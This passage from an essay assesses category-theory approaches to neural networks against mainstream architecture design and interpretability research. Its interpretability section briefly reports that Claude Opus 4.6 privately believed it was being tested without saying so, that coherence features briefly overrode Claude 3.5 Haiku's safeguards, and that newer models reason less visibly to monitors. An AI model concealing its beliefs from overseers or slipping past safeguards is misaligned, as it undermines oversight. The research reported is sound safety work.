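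Training by gradient descent requires a continuous version of this mechanism. Dudzik says the simplest known example is the Hopf fibration, which maps a three-dimensional sphere onto a two-dimensional one, with a circle of points mapping to each point. The larger sphere can't be separated into a two-dimensional sphere and an independent circle, just as addition on the numbers from 0 to 99 can't be separated into independent addition on each digit. An engineer would be unlikely to think of this while adjusting a transformer. But the Hopf fibration comes from topology, and nobody on the podcast describes a trained network that uses it.

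Defenders also argue that exact language exposes vagueness and error, and interpretability has plenty of vagueness. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers need "a clearer ontology of computation in neural networks", because theories about circuits make very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit. This is an argument for precise definitions, but they don't have to be categorical. The clearest errors that categorical work has exposed were in earlier categorical papers, while Sutter and colleagues used a proof and experiments, without category theory, to find the most serious weakness in causal abstraction.

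The last reply is that the benefits may come late. The position paper is less than three years old, and mathematicians developed group theory more than a century before anyone used it to design neural networks. This is reasonable, but people can say the same of any theory that hasn't yet worked. Gavranović and Lessard sounded less patient in 2024, when they reported "fantastic progress" in a comment reproduced in *Any thoughts on Symbolica?* and said they had already done some of the research that the position paper would advocate.

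### Where current architectures came from

Developers of open-weight models publish their architectures, so we can trace where the main design changes came from. There have been fewer of these changes than one might expect from the number of new models. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how similar recent models still are to GPT-2, released in 2019. The table draws mainly on two of his other surveys, *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* and *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

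| Design change | What it does | Where it came from | Some models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Several query heads share keys and values | Google, 2023 | Llama 3, Qwen3, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Stores keys and values in compressed form | DeepSeek, 2024 | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 |
| Sliding-window attention | Lets some layers read only recent tokens | Work on long documents, around 2020 | Gemma 3, Olmo 3, Trinity Large |
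| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Learns which earlier tokens to read | DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 |
| Hybrid linear layers | Replace most attention layers with a memory of fixed size | Research on linear attention and recurrent networks | Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Ling 2.5 |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through a few of many subnetworks | Research from 1991, scaled up at Google in 2017 | Nearly all the largest models |
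| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens ahead | Meta, 2024 | DeepSeek V3, Step 3.5 Flash |

None of these changes came from categorical work. Most of them reduce the memory or computation needed to process long texts. A language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. If 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, the cache shrinks to a quarter of its size. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers read only the last 1,024 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, six layers therefore store 136,192 positions instead of 786,432, a reduction of 83%.

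Engineers chose between such designs by testing them. Google's tests on Gemma 3 suggested that its heavy use of short attention windows reduced quality only slightly. DeepSeek found that grouped-query attention did worse than ordinary attention, while its own compressed version matched ordinary attention and could even do better. Raschka reports hearing from colleagues that compression works well only in large models, which a diagram of the two mechanisms would not show. Sarvam, for instance, used compression in a model with 105 billion parameters and kept grouped queries in one with 30 billion.

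The hybrid layers are the most interesting case for the position paper, because they fit its theory so well. Linear attention keeps a running memory M, a matrix, and adds vkᵀ to it for each new key k and value v. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen's engineers adopted in 2025, changes the update to

M′ = αM + β(v − αMk)kᵀ.

The gate α controls how much of the old memory is kept, and β controls how far the new value replaces the one stored for that key. Suppose the memory returns 10 for a key of length 1, and the same key now arrives with the value 4. Linear attention adds the two, so the memory returns 14. With both gates set to 1, Gated DeltaNet returns 4 because it overwrites the old value.

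Both updates are folds over a list, so the position paper's theory covers both and gives no basis for preferring one. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule, an error-correcting learning rule from 1960, with the gating of Mamba-2, an earlier recurrent design. Kimi Linear refines the gate and keeps one full attention layer for every three linear ones. According to *Foundation Model Engineering*, Kimi Linear's model card reports up to 75% less cache and up to six times faster text generation with a million tokens of context. The 75% figure is to be expected, since three in four layers no longer need a growing cache.

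Weight tying is another comparison, because one hope in the position paper is to determine when it is correct. Many small language models use one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and its transpose to turn vectors back into scores for tokens. Raschka writes that in his experience, this saves parameters but almost always makes training go worse. Nanbeige 4.1, a model with 3 billion parameters, drops the tying but otherwise closely follows Llama 3.2. It is useful for an engineer to know how much accuracy tying loses and how much memory it saves, which can't be worked out from algebra alone.

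Raschka's surveys cover only open models, and a company that doesn't publish its designs could be using a categorical idea. But the surveys do show that designers could make seven important changes without category theory.

### What interpretability has found without it

Interpretability researchers have learned a lot about trained models without categorical definitions. Two March 2025 papers in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* cover attribution graphs, which trace the steps a model takes in answering a single prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Another graph, for a harmful instruction, showed that features promoting coherent sentences briefly overrode the model's safeguards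 before it refused, as IBM describes in *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. The method has serious limits, though. The graphs describe only a substitute for the model, and they gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a more complete explanation of a narrower behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that refusal features on the query side of attention interacted with harm features on the key side and drew attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers present this work as preliminary, but it explains a trained model's behaviour in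 terms of queries and keys, the kind of explanation that Khatri and colleagues had doubted, and the suppression result supports it.

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the circuits for simple coding tasks in weight-sparse transformers were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. In one circuit, which closes quoted text, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of equal ability. The bilinear networks need far less computing power than sparse models, so the work closest to the categorical framework compares well on this measure.

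In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Gauderis and colleagues' definition of faithfulness similarly requires a map from explanations back to functions. Engineers used the two trained models before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with other methods.

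Some researchers have also returned to studying individual neurons, which many had given up on because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel's author, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

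Cammarata, at the company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models by counting how many neurons each one needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons is very hard to read, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

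This revival also runs against the trend away from single neurons that Gauderis and colleagues describe, so for now the field seems to be moving in both directions.

The leading teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described a case where adding a vector to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models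 do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that turn activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Mainstream methods have produced many more findings than categorical ones, but not the complete, composable explanations that categorical definitions describe. Their difficulties show that this goal is hard even for well-equipped teams, but they don't show that a categorical approach would succeed.

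### How fair is the comparison?

The two sides have very different resources. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, and the paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors, with access to Anthropic's own models. The 2026 framework based on description length comes from a workshop paper by five people, two of them without an institution. Khatri and colleagues trained models of at most five layers, while DeepSeek could test its attention variants on models it meant to release.

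The table also reflects selection, because surveys of leading models list only the few changes to the transformer that survived out of a great many proposed. Most non-categorical designs never reached a leading model either. So few designs have come from category theory that we would expect none in the table even if they were as good as the average proposal. Their absence shows that category theory was unnecessary for the designs in the table, but it is only weak evidence that category theory leads to worse ones.

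Resources are only part of the explanation, however. A handful of university researchers developed FlashAttention. Three people at MIT and Nvidia designed Gated DeltaNet and tested it on models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters before Qwen's engineers used it in much larger ones. Shone and Dunlap's two-person study of neurons used open models. A small group can therefore influence leading models if it shows a clear advantage at moderate scale. Apart from the work on bilinear layers, categorical designs have rarely been tested at that scale.

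The two sides overlap somewhat. Kola Ayonrinde, who wrote the 2026 framework with four others, also led a project that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. The project improved a tool that reads the concepts in a model's middle layers by averaging derivatives over many positions in a text. The new version groups similar activations, computes an average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The method uses calculus and clustering, although at least one of its designers knew the categorical alternative well.

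It is fairer to compare small groups that worked on the same problem, and those comparisons give mixed results. Dudzik and colleagues had an elegant condition for asynchronous graph networks, but it was Solodova and colleagues who ran networks asynchronously. In work on graph symmetry, de Haan and colleagues used naturality to derive a weight-sharing rule that the usual approach would probably not have produced, although they needed a more practical substitute for irregular graphs.
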